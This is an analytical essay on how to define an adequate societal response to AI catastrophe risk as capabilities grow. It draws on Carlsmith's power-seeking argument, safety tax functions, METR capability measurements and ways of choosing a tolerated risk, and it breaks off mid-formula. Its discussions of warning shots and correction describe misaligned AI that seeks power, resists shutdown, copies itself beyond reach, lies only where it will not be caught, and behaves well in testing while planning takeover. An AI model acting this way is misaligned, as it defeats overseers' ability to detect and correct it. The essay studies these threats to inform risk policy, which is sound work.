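# Defining an adequate societal response to AI risk as AI capabilities rise

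## Societal correction in arguments about AI catastrophe

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that advanced AI systems will cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of these estimates depend partly on a guess about how people will respond. If AI systems start to do serious harm, governments, companies, researchers and the public will act, but their response may not be enough. Some forecasters estimate the probability of an "adequate" response. Adequacy is hard to define because it depends on how capable the AI systems are when the response comes and how much danger people are willing to accept.

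The guess about society enters the estimates because of how people construct them. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), who distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy, point out that no comparable set of past cases exists for AI. So people who want a number tend to write an argument as a chain of premises, give each premise a conditional probability (the probability that it is true if the earlier ones are), and multiply these together. For example, if the chance of rain is 50%, and the chance that the organisers call off a match given rain is 40%, then the chance that it rains and they call off the match is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Splitting the argument up adds no evidence, but it lets two people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree on.

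### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes a leading argument of this form. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then investigating how much weight to give to risks from AI. He made it public in April 2021 and posted it as a preprint in 2022.

The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by acquiring power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

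Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned when a fault in its objectives makes it behave in ways its designers did not intend. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, but it is still trying to do what its designers wanted. Misaligned behaviour is usually competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Most of it would not threaten anyone's future. Carlsmith imagines a program running an electrical grid which, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. This is misaligned and harmful, but contained. If the program also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being taken off the grid, it would be engaged in misaligned power-seeking, which is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of a problem with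 the system's objectives. Carlsmith expects this to be common among misaligned APS systems, since power is useful for almost any objective, though he counts this among the steps where his own concepts are most likely to mislead.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows. Each probability assumes that all the premises before it are true.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
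2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (in 2021 dollars): 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity: 40%.
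6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat the figure as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The figure is also a lower bound, as Rohin Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the report, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. In November 2025, announcing his move to the AI developer Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future.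 That probability has no 2070 deadline, so it does not show how much his original estimate has changed.

### Correction and warning shots

Everything that people might do to stop a misaligned system comes between premise 3 and premise 5. Carlsmith calls this correction, which means that people notice an AI system is seeking power its makers did not intend, and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Correction is easy when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It might be very hard when a system has hacked its way out and copied itself onto computers around the world, because nobody knows where all the copies are. People may notice the problem and be equally determined to fix it in both cases, but in the second the system has done more before they respond.

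Correction is harder here than with other dangerous technologies because a strategically aware system with the wrong objectives might try to avoid being corrected. Radioactive contamination is difficult to clean up, but it does not resist the attempt. Whether such a system succeeds would depend on the opposition as well as its own abilities, and Carlsmith does not assume that it would win. It would need computing power, money, secrecy and perhaps human helpers, and it would have to seek them in a world with better defences than in 2021, some of them run by other AI systems. He thinks correction "might well" be enough to avert catastrophe, though he does not think this is guaranteed.

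Much of the hope for correction rests on what Carlsmith calls warning shots, which are contained failures of AI systems that give evidence of a larger danger before it is out of hand. Weak systems should supply some, since they are easier to catch and worse at foreseeing that they will be caught. If early AI agents lie to their operators or try to break out of a test environment, for example, researchers learn something about the methods that produced those agents, and learning it earlier gives them more time to respond. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel for the optimistic conclusion that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not go ahead with systems that keep failing in the same alarming way.

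Carlsmith finds this too optimistic for three reasons. First, recognising a problem does not solve it. Second, and worse, some apparent solutions correct a system's observable behaviour without changing its objectives. For example, if developers train a lying system by penalising the lies they catch, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid the kinds of lies they catch. The training itself could give it information about which kinds those are.

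Carlsmith's second reason is that overt misbehaviour, which would warn people of a problem, should become rarer as capability rises, whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault. More capable systems are better at working out what their overseers want to see and which bids for power would fail. People could then take the lack of incidents as success, or conclude that the earlier incidents came from stupidity that more capable systems have outgrown. The most telling warnings also cannot come very early, because a system needs a fairly good model of itself, its testers and the difference between a test and the real thing to behave well in testing while planning to seize power later. A language model getting its facts wrong is not a warning of this kind. He even allows that the period of visible misbehaviour might never arrive, since a system may come to understand the advantages of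 power and the disadvantages of getting caught at nearly the same time.

The third reason is that some people may press on even if everyone knows the existing methods are inadequate, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because the profit, military advantage or short-term benefit seems worth it. This puts pressure on more careful competitors. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet more than thirty years later emissions remained an unsolved problem. He grants that the comparison is loose. An AI system that steals money or disables infrastructure does immediate damage that is traceable to a company, whereas the harm from burning coal is slow and falls mostly on others. The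 third reason may therefore be weaker for AI than the climate record suggests. This difference doesn't weaken the first two reasons, which would apply even to a society that took every warning seriously.

### Responses that build on one another

After a serious AI incident, society can correct more than the system that failed. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, governments might negotiate agreements and engineers might change their standards, so that later systems are built and used more carefully. Carlsmith calls these corrective feedback loops. He finds it plausible that failures would grow more severe for some time, with AI systems stealing money or manipulating people on a large scale, and that humans would contain each one. A frightening enough failure could lead to measures that now seem out of the question, such as a worldwide ban on certain automated systems.

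Some history supports Carlsmith. Well-publicised accidents helped to cut the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. There are fewer nuclear weapons, in fewer hands, than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. Human cloning has been technically within reach, but people have mostly left it alone, chiefly on ethical grounds. These cases show that societies can forgo a technology that a simple analysis of incentives would have predicted. They show less about whether the response will suit the danger. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good, so a strong reaction can still be a poor one. These technologies also could not conceal their own faults from the people deciding whether to restrain them.

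Carlsmith thinks concealment is one way the loops could fail. A misaligned system might behave well long after deployment, waiting until a bid for power is worth the risk. The loops could also fail if AI capabilities escalate very quickly, for instance because AI systems do more and more of the research, since society would have less time to learn from one failure before the next, larger one. A third problem is that a safe method may require extra resources or produce a less capable system, a penalty that researchers call an alignment tax. Unless developers coordinate, those who accept this penalty, including anyone using well-behaved AI systems to defend against badly behaved ones, fall behind those who do not.

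### Where the response enters the calculation

All of this has to find its way into six numbers, and it does so at two of them. The first is premise 4. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before AI systems cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion, so for premise 4 to be true, people must have failed to answer those warnings adequately. The second is premise 5. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a very long way from the disempowerment of everyone, and in that gap the world may still pull itself together. (Regulation and legal liability also figure in his reasons for premise 3, but there they are deterrents that developers face when deciding whether to deploy.)

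If the first three premises are true, his figures imply a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar failure happens, a 39% chance that one happens but stops short of general disempowerment (65% × 60%), and a 26% chance that the failures lead to general disempowerment (65% × 40%). The total depends heavily on these judgments about society. Someone who accepted his other four figures but put premises 4 and 5 at 80% each would get a total of about 13% instead of 5%.

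His 35% rests on two grounds besides the possibility of an adequate response to early warnings. The systems might have limited abilities or short time horizons, and so do less damage, and companies have ordinary reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale with or without an earlier warning. He does not divide the 35% among the three, so it should not be read as his probability of an adequate response. The same goes for premise 5, where power-seeking might fall short of disempowerment because people stopped it or because the systems were never capable of more.

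Premise 5 also requires forecasters to imagine how a society would respond after it has, by assumption, let earlier warnings go by. That history is evidence that it responds badly, but it has also just suffered a disaster several times the size of Katrina, which might change its habits. Carlsmith acknowledges that the difficulty of really supposing the earlier premises true is a known problem with estimates like his. The problem is acute for a premise about social reactions, because the forecaster must predict how people will behave after living through events that no public has yet seen.

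### Targets without a threshold

Carlsmith comes closest to defining an adequate response at the end of his discussion of feedback loops. He suggests that it would probably have to address at least one of the factors that caused the problem: the technical difficulty of making APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, the strong incentives to deploy such systems even at the risk of failure, or the number of actors in a position to take that risk. By this standard, fining the company at fault would probably be inadequate if it left all three factors unchanged.

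But it is a list of targets, with no minimum standard for an adequate response. It does not specify how far the incentives must fall, or how many reckless developers are too many. It also leaves unclear when a single factor is enough, since "one or more" covers both a world that has solved the technical problem and one that has merely made some progress on it. His later writing supplies part of what is missing. In the 2025 post he judged that no one had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning a plan that would reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment to what "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept". This ties adequacy to the risk that remains once the plan is in place, which is surely right, although he does not say what level of risk such a civilisation would accept.

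A fixed list of measures, however strict, can become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable. Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that even if people correct the problem at one level of capability, they need solutions that keep working as the systems become more powerful. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), likewise wants restraints that apply afresh at each new stage of development, without assuming that one stage settles the matter for good. For example, switching a system off is enough if it has opened a Bitcoin wallet inside a laboratory, but if it has copied itself onto machines nobody can list, the same action removes only one copy. A single probability for an adequate response is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which of these systems the response has to handle.

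## Stating the threshold as a function of capability

The way an adequate response depends on capability is simple enough to write down.

### The definition

The capability level, C, is how much AI systems can do at a given time on some stated measure. The response, R, is what governments, companies, researchers and the public do about the risk. R has to describe actions, such as passing a licensing law or closing certain data centres, because a response defined by its success ("a response that prevents catastrophe") would be adequate by definition and leave forecasters nothing to forecast. A response scale is an ordered list of responses, from no action to the strongest considered.

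The remaining risk, r(C, R), is the chance of catastrophe over a stated period when AI systems are at level C and response R is in place. Whoever uses the definition must also choose a tolerated risk, T, a choice that rests on values as well as facts. With these in hand:

- R is adequate at C if r(C, R) ≤ T.
- The adequacy threshold at C, written R*(C), is the least R on the scale for which r(C, R) ≤ T.

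A forecaster's probability of an adequate response at level C is then the probability that the actual response will be at least R*(C), given that AI systems reach that level. This separates the mostly technical question of how large a response is needed from the mostly political question of whether people will carry it out. Two forecasters can agree entirely about the politics and still give very different probabilities because they disagree about how large a response is needed.

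Using the word "least" assumes that every step up the scale leaves less risk. This could be false. For example, a strict national ban might drive development to a country with less careful companies and leave more risk than a milder law. In that case, checking each response against T separately is safer than relying on a threshold. At some level of capability, there may also be no adequate response on the scale, and then the probability of an adequate response is zero whatever society does.

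### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that with no response the risk of catastrophe is 1% at capability level 1, 10% at level 2 and 50% at level 3. A weak response halves the risk, a medium one cuts it to a tenth and a strong one cuts it to a hundredth. Suppose also that at every level there is a 90% chance of getting at least a weak response, a 60% chance of at least a medium one and a 10% chance of a strong one.

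| Response | Chance of at least this much | Remaining risk at level 1 | Remaining risk at level 2 | Remaining risk at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Weak | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Strong | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Suppose the tolerated risk is 1%. At capability level 1, doing nothing is adequate, so the probability of an adequate response is 100%. At level 2, an adequate response must be at least medium, and the probability is 60%. At level 3, only a strong response is adequate, and the probability is 10%. The forecaster's view of society is the same in all three cases. Someone who heard only the 60% and 10% figures, a year apart, might well think the forecaster had lost faith in governments.

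If the question does not specify a capability level, the answer may not match the probability at any level. A forecaster who thought the three levels equally likely and gave one overall figure would say about 57%. The exact wording of the rule also matters, because two of the remaining risks in the table are exactly 1%. If the rule required the risk to be below 1% instead of at most 1%, level 1 would need a weak response and level 2 a strong one, and the probabilities for the three levels would be 90%, 10% and 10%. Real estimates of remaining risk are much too rough to distinguish below 1% from exactly 1%, so a forecaster whose estimate falls near the tolerated risk should say so.

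The least realistic assumption is that the chances of each response stay fixed. People who have lived through level 2 may have seen frightening failures, and a strong response that once looked absurd might then have wide support. Suppose growing alarm raises the chance of at least a medium response to 75% at level 2, and the chance of a strong response to 40% at level 3. The probability of an adequate response still falls, from 100% at level 1 to 75% at level 2 and 40% at level 3, because the threshold rises faster than the alarm. For the probability to stay the same between levels 2 and 3, the chance of a strong response at level 3 would have to be 75%.

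Alarm may also not grow at all. If more capable systems misbehave less visibly, as Carlsmith argues, alarm could fade just as the danger increases. Banks and hospitals that rely on level 3 systems would also lose more from restricting them than they would have lost from restricting level 2 systems. Some of the strongest responses would stop AI systems from ever reaching level 3, so reaching it would be some evidence that society was not inclined to respond strongly.

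### Safety taxes

In the example, the threshold rises at each of the three levels. Whether a real threshold would keep rising depends on the kind of problem. In 2024 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to describe the possibilities with what he called safety tax functions. He noticed that people discuss AI safety in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Some hope to find a solution to misalignment, after which the effort can stop. Others speak of a safety tax, a share of resources that goes into safety for as long as the technology is in use.

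Cotton-Barratt asks how much safety, S, a technology needs at each level of capability, C. For some problems, the requirement rises until someone finds a solution and then levels off. Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in far larger buildings than anyone first had in mind. For others, such as computer security, the requirement keeps rising because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in. Most problems combine both patterns. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly longer. In computer security, a particular hole often has a clean fix, even though new holes keep appearing.

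To compare S with C, he measures both by total investment, in dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax is the ratio S/C, which is broader than the alignment tax on a particular safe method. If the tax is a constant t, then S = tC, so log S = log C + log t. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each constant tax is a straight line at 45 degrees, and higher taxes give higher lines. If the requirement for some technology always stays below the 10% line, a society that spends ten cents on safety for every dollar on capability will always have spent enough. For a problem with a one-off solution, the tax falls as spending on capability grows. If the solution costs $10 million to find and almost nothing to apply, the tax is 10% when total spending on capability reaches $100 million, and 0.1% when it reaches $10 billion.

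He expects the typical tax to rise to a peak and then settle at a long-run level. A weak technology needs little safety work. A mature one needs no further research, so the tax covers only the running cost of using it safely. In between, people have to pay for the research as well. There may be several peaks, or none higher than the long-run level if the safety research happens early. He guesses that how hard it is for society to keep up depends mostly on how high the peak is, then on how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and where the tax ends up. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, while a peak that requires investing a thousand times as much in safety as in capability would take very serious coordination.

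Because no technology is perfectly safe, Cotton-Barratt draws a set of contours, each showing the investment needed to keep risk within a particular tolerance as capability grows. The 1% contour is the adequacy threshold R*(C) for a tolerated risk of 1%, with the response measured as spending. The contours can also be used to estimate risk, by seeing which ones the tax society is likely to pay would cross. For a well-understood hazard, the contours are close together because a little extra redundancy adds a lot of safety. For AI, they may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and lowering the tolerated risk from 10% to 1% could then raise the threshold enormously.

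Spending is a poor measure of some responses, though. A treaty might cost almost nothing to run yet remove much of the risk. Money also cannot always substitute for time, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Some safety work can begin only once systems reach a certain capability, and some needs long thought.

### When AI does the research

In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt argued that AI is unusual because, unlike better solar panels, it might help people do research and sign treaties. He expects AI systems eventually to carry out most of the research that makes AI more capable and most of the research that makes it safer. How much progress a dollar buys in each field will then depend on how good AI is at that field. If AI gets good at capability research first, the same money will advance capabilities faster than safety, so society will have to put a larger share into safety than if AI gets good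 at safety research first. AI might also help companies and governments reach agreements, which would make a high safety tax easier to pay if the help arrived before the tax peaked.

He guesses that the peak comes when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than humans at research and strategic planning. Systems about as capable as humans would struggle to gain power of their own or to run a secret rival laboratory, given the computing power required, and one hiding inside a leading laboratory would have to evade staff looking for it. He thinks that by the time systems far exceed human ability, researchers will probably have found ways to build minds that need little supervision. In between, one kind of research may be far more automated than the other, and he suspects capability research will be ahead because its progress is easier to score. He is not very confident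 in any of this. If he is right, the adequacy threshold rises and then falls, so a response that is too weak at one level of capability might be enough at a higher one, provided society gets past the peak.

Some recent evidence fits his suspicion about scoring. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, added tasks that call for judgment to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet they continued to improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train a model by rewarding it for success. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, so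 capability research may well be ahead for now. One round of tests is weak evidence, though, and the order could change.

### What the capability level measures

These results also show that treating C as a single number leaves out some of the differences between a model's abilities. A model can be excellent at writing code and poor at deciding what is worth testing.

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known single measure of AI capability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take human experts. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its results varied among tasks of similar length. Of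 the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Two systems with the same horizon could therefore pose very different risks. If one is much better at persuading people or at noticing when someone is testing it, the same response will leave more risk from that system. A forecaster who uses the horizon as C is in effect averaging r(C, R) over the systems that might have that horizon. Measurements are also becoming less reliable for the longest horizons, where they matter most. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it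 had added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Treating R as a single number is also a problem because some responses have no natural order. For example, a strict licensing law for AI products is not clearly stronger or weaker than a loose cap on computing power. If the danger comes from a system that a company uses only internally, the licensing law does nothing about it, however strict it is. Two moderate measures together might also achieve more than one severe one. There may therefore be several minimally adequate responses, and the threshold becomes a list of alternatives, such as "either the cap, or licensing together with inspections". Forecasters can still work with such a list, though it is less tidy than a single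 number.

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whose capability counts. The best released system is the easiest to assess, since outsiders can test it. The best system anywhere is closer to the source of the danger, but it may be inside a company that does not discuss it. The choice can change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes unmistakable only when its internal models are included. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread with entries from 2026, replies that the public scores already show Anthropic speeding up in late 2025. Both agree that Anthropic got faster, and whichever is right about the public models, a law that applies only to released systems would not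 cover the internal ones.

A third option is to define the threshold by a specific dangerous ability instead of a general measure. Anthropic does something like this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the policy's thresholds, which applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. A specific ability is closer to the danger than a general score, but people can still disagree about whether a system has it. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already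 met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Much of this disagreement comes from the words "or expects" in the threshold's definition.

### The delay before a response takes effect

A legislature that notices a danger today may need years to pass a law and give companies time to comply. The law has to be adequate for the systems that exist at the end of that time. If a measure of capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, systems at the end will be 2^(L/D) times as capable on that measure. If the response takes two years, systems will be 8 times as capable with a doubling every eight months, and 64 times as capable with a doubling every four months.

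Both rates are realistic. METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months before the November 2026 update. In the invented example, suppose legislators begin work on a medium response at level 2, where it would leave a 1% risk, which is just adequate. If systems have reached level 3 by the time the law takes effect, it will leave a 5% risk. The legislators should have compared R with the later capability level, and they also need to count the risk people face before the law takes effect.

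Legislators could pass a law in advance that comes into force when systems reach a stated level. That would remove most of the delay, but someone would still have to recognise that systems had reached that level, which takes time. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after mid-July. At the faster of the two rates, that is almost a doubling, and the reviewers had far more access than a government inspector could count on.

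"Eight times as capable" refers to the measure, and there is no reason to think it means eight times as dangerous. Equal multiples on the measure are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

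The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at the four-month rate, so a law triggered by a particular horizon could take effect about five months too early or too late. Even a 10% error in a four-month doubling time compounds over a long delay, turning the multiple of 64 into anything from about 44 to about 102.

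### When the pace itself changes

The calculation above uses one doubling time for the whole two years, but progress at one leading developer appears to have sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers the findings, which METR published in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

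To see what this does to the delay, suppose that a measure had been doubling every eight months and that the pace then doubles. The doubling time falls to four months, and the multiple after two years goes from 8 to 64, which is 8 squared. If the pace doubled only halfway through the two years, the multiple would be about 23. METR's range makes a very large difference here. An acceleration of 1.3 gives a multiple of about 15, and an acceleration of 3 gives 512. (The index and the time horizon are different measures, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict anyone's horizon.)

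The estimate depends on some debatable choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Even so, professional forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the finding implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given that pace a probability below 4%. A threshold fixed to a calendar date based on those forecasts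 would already have needed revision.

Whether the pace will keep changing depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though it thought other factors had mattered when the acceleration began. If so, AI must already be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra estimates how much by dividing capability growth into two sources, better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress. For the total to double while computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three. Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments is held fixed, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times the labour. After allowing for the easy ideas being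 found first, Cotra arrives at a boost to labour of very roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff have informally reported. On this account, the boost should grow as models improve, and the doubling time would keep shrinking as C rises.

Nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and they then kept improving at the new rate. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have had the same one-off acceleration a year later. If so, a forecaster should switch once to the shorter doubling time and then keep using it. Non-public evidence that METR saw counts against this explanation, but METR's own view that other factors contributed in late 2025 gives it some support.

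Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that computing power for experiments stays fixed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This affects what counts as an adequate response because, if he is right, limiting computing power for experiments would lengthen the doubling time, and AI systems would be less capable than they otherwise would be when legislators' other measures took effect.

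## Choosing the tolerated risk and the time it covers

Faster progress changes how much risk a response leaves. It doesn't change how much risk people should accept, and no measurement of AI systems could settle that. Suppose two forecasters agree on every figure in the invented example, but one tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other tolerates 5%. They will still give different probabilities of an adequate response:

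| Tolerated risk | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Raising the tolerated risk from 1% to 5% makes a weak response sufficient at level 2, so the probability of an adequate response rises from 60% to 90%. At level 3, a medium response becomes sufficient, and the probability rises from 10% to 60%. That is a larger change than growing alarm produced in the earlier version of the example, even though no one's beliefs about AI or politics have changed.

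Anyone who states a threshold for an adequate response has made a value judgement, whether or not they mention it. They can set a fixed limit on risk, compare the risk with what it would be without the AI system in question, or look for the point where the harms of further caution outweigh its benefits.

### A fixed ceiling

Many industries already set limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), think AI companies and regulators should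 start to define such limits too.

The best argument for a ceiling is that it commits people in advance. A company that has already built a system has a strong incentive to decide that its estimated risk is acceptable. But tolerance can also drift in people with no commercial interest. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, once gave a talk on how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon, and later regretted the talk's tone. He thought that companies following a plan like his within ten years would run a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover, which he called totally unacceptable for them to impose on the world. Yet the figure had come to feel low to him, partly because his own estimate had once been much higher and partly because he spent so much time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. He noticed this through conversations with two colleagues. In the invented example,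 someone whose tolerance drifted in this way from 1% to 10% would conclude at level 2 that society need not respond.

There is no agreed way to choose a specific ceiling on risk. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators have copied other industries. Many have settled on a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for any individual. A 1% chance over ten years of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would expose each person to a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, a thousand times that limit. A 1% tolerance would therefore be very permissive for a power station, although it sounds strict in discussions of AI.

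It is also unclear how to extend these limits to disasters affecting all of humanity. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators deliberately set disproportionately strict limits for large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² per year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Applied to eight billion deaths, the formula would allow a probability of roughly one in 6 × 10²² per year, far lower than the chance of an asteroid killing everyone.

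The more practical objection is that a ceiling is only as reliable as the risk estimate compared with it, and a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger which precautions, and then base their decisions mostly on those capabilities. This makes the decisions easier to check, but someone still has to judge how much risk remains after the precautions.

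### No more risk than without the system

A company can instead measure marginal risk, the difference in risk between the world with its system and the world without it, and go ahead if the system makes catastrophe no more likely. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, since it makes little sense to hold a developer responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

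For loss of control over AI, what the rule permits depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world without advanced AI, any chance of losing control is an increase, so the rule forbids almost everything. It may permit almost anything if the baseline already includes competitors' systems. Suppose six companies are building equally dangerous systems, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether five of them go ahead or all six do. Each company can truthfully claim that its own system adds no risk, so all six pass the test even though the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Koessler and colleagues worry about this situation, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

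Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the serious counterargument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, a single company can reasonably consider marginal risk. But marginal risk cannot define an adequate response by society, because society's response includes what the other five companies do. Shlegeris made a similar distinction about his own plan, which he thought made sense only for developers in dire circumstances that would themselves result from a massive failure to coordinate.

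### Where further caution costs more than it saves

An economist would probably start with the price of reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a representative person who spends part of their income on reducing the risk of extinction from AI and consumes the rest. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and those who survive it enjoy the remainder of their lives. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into

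s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

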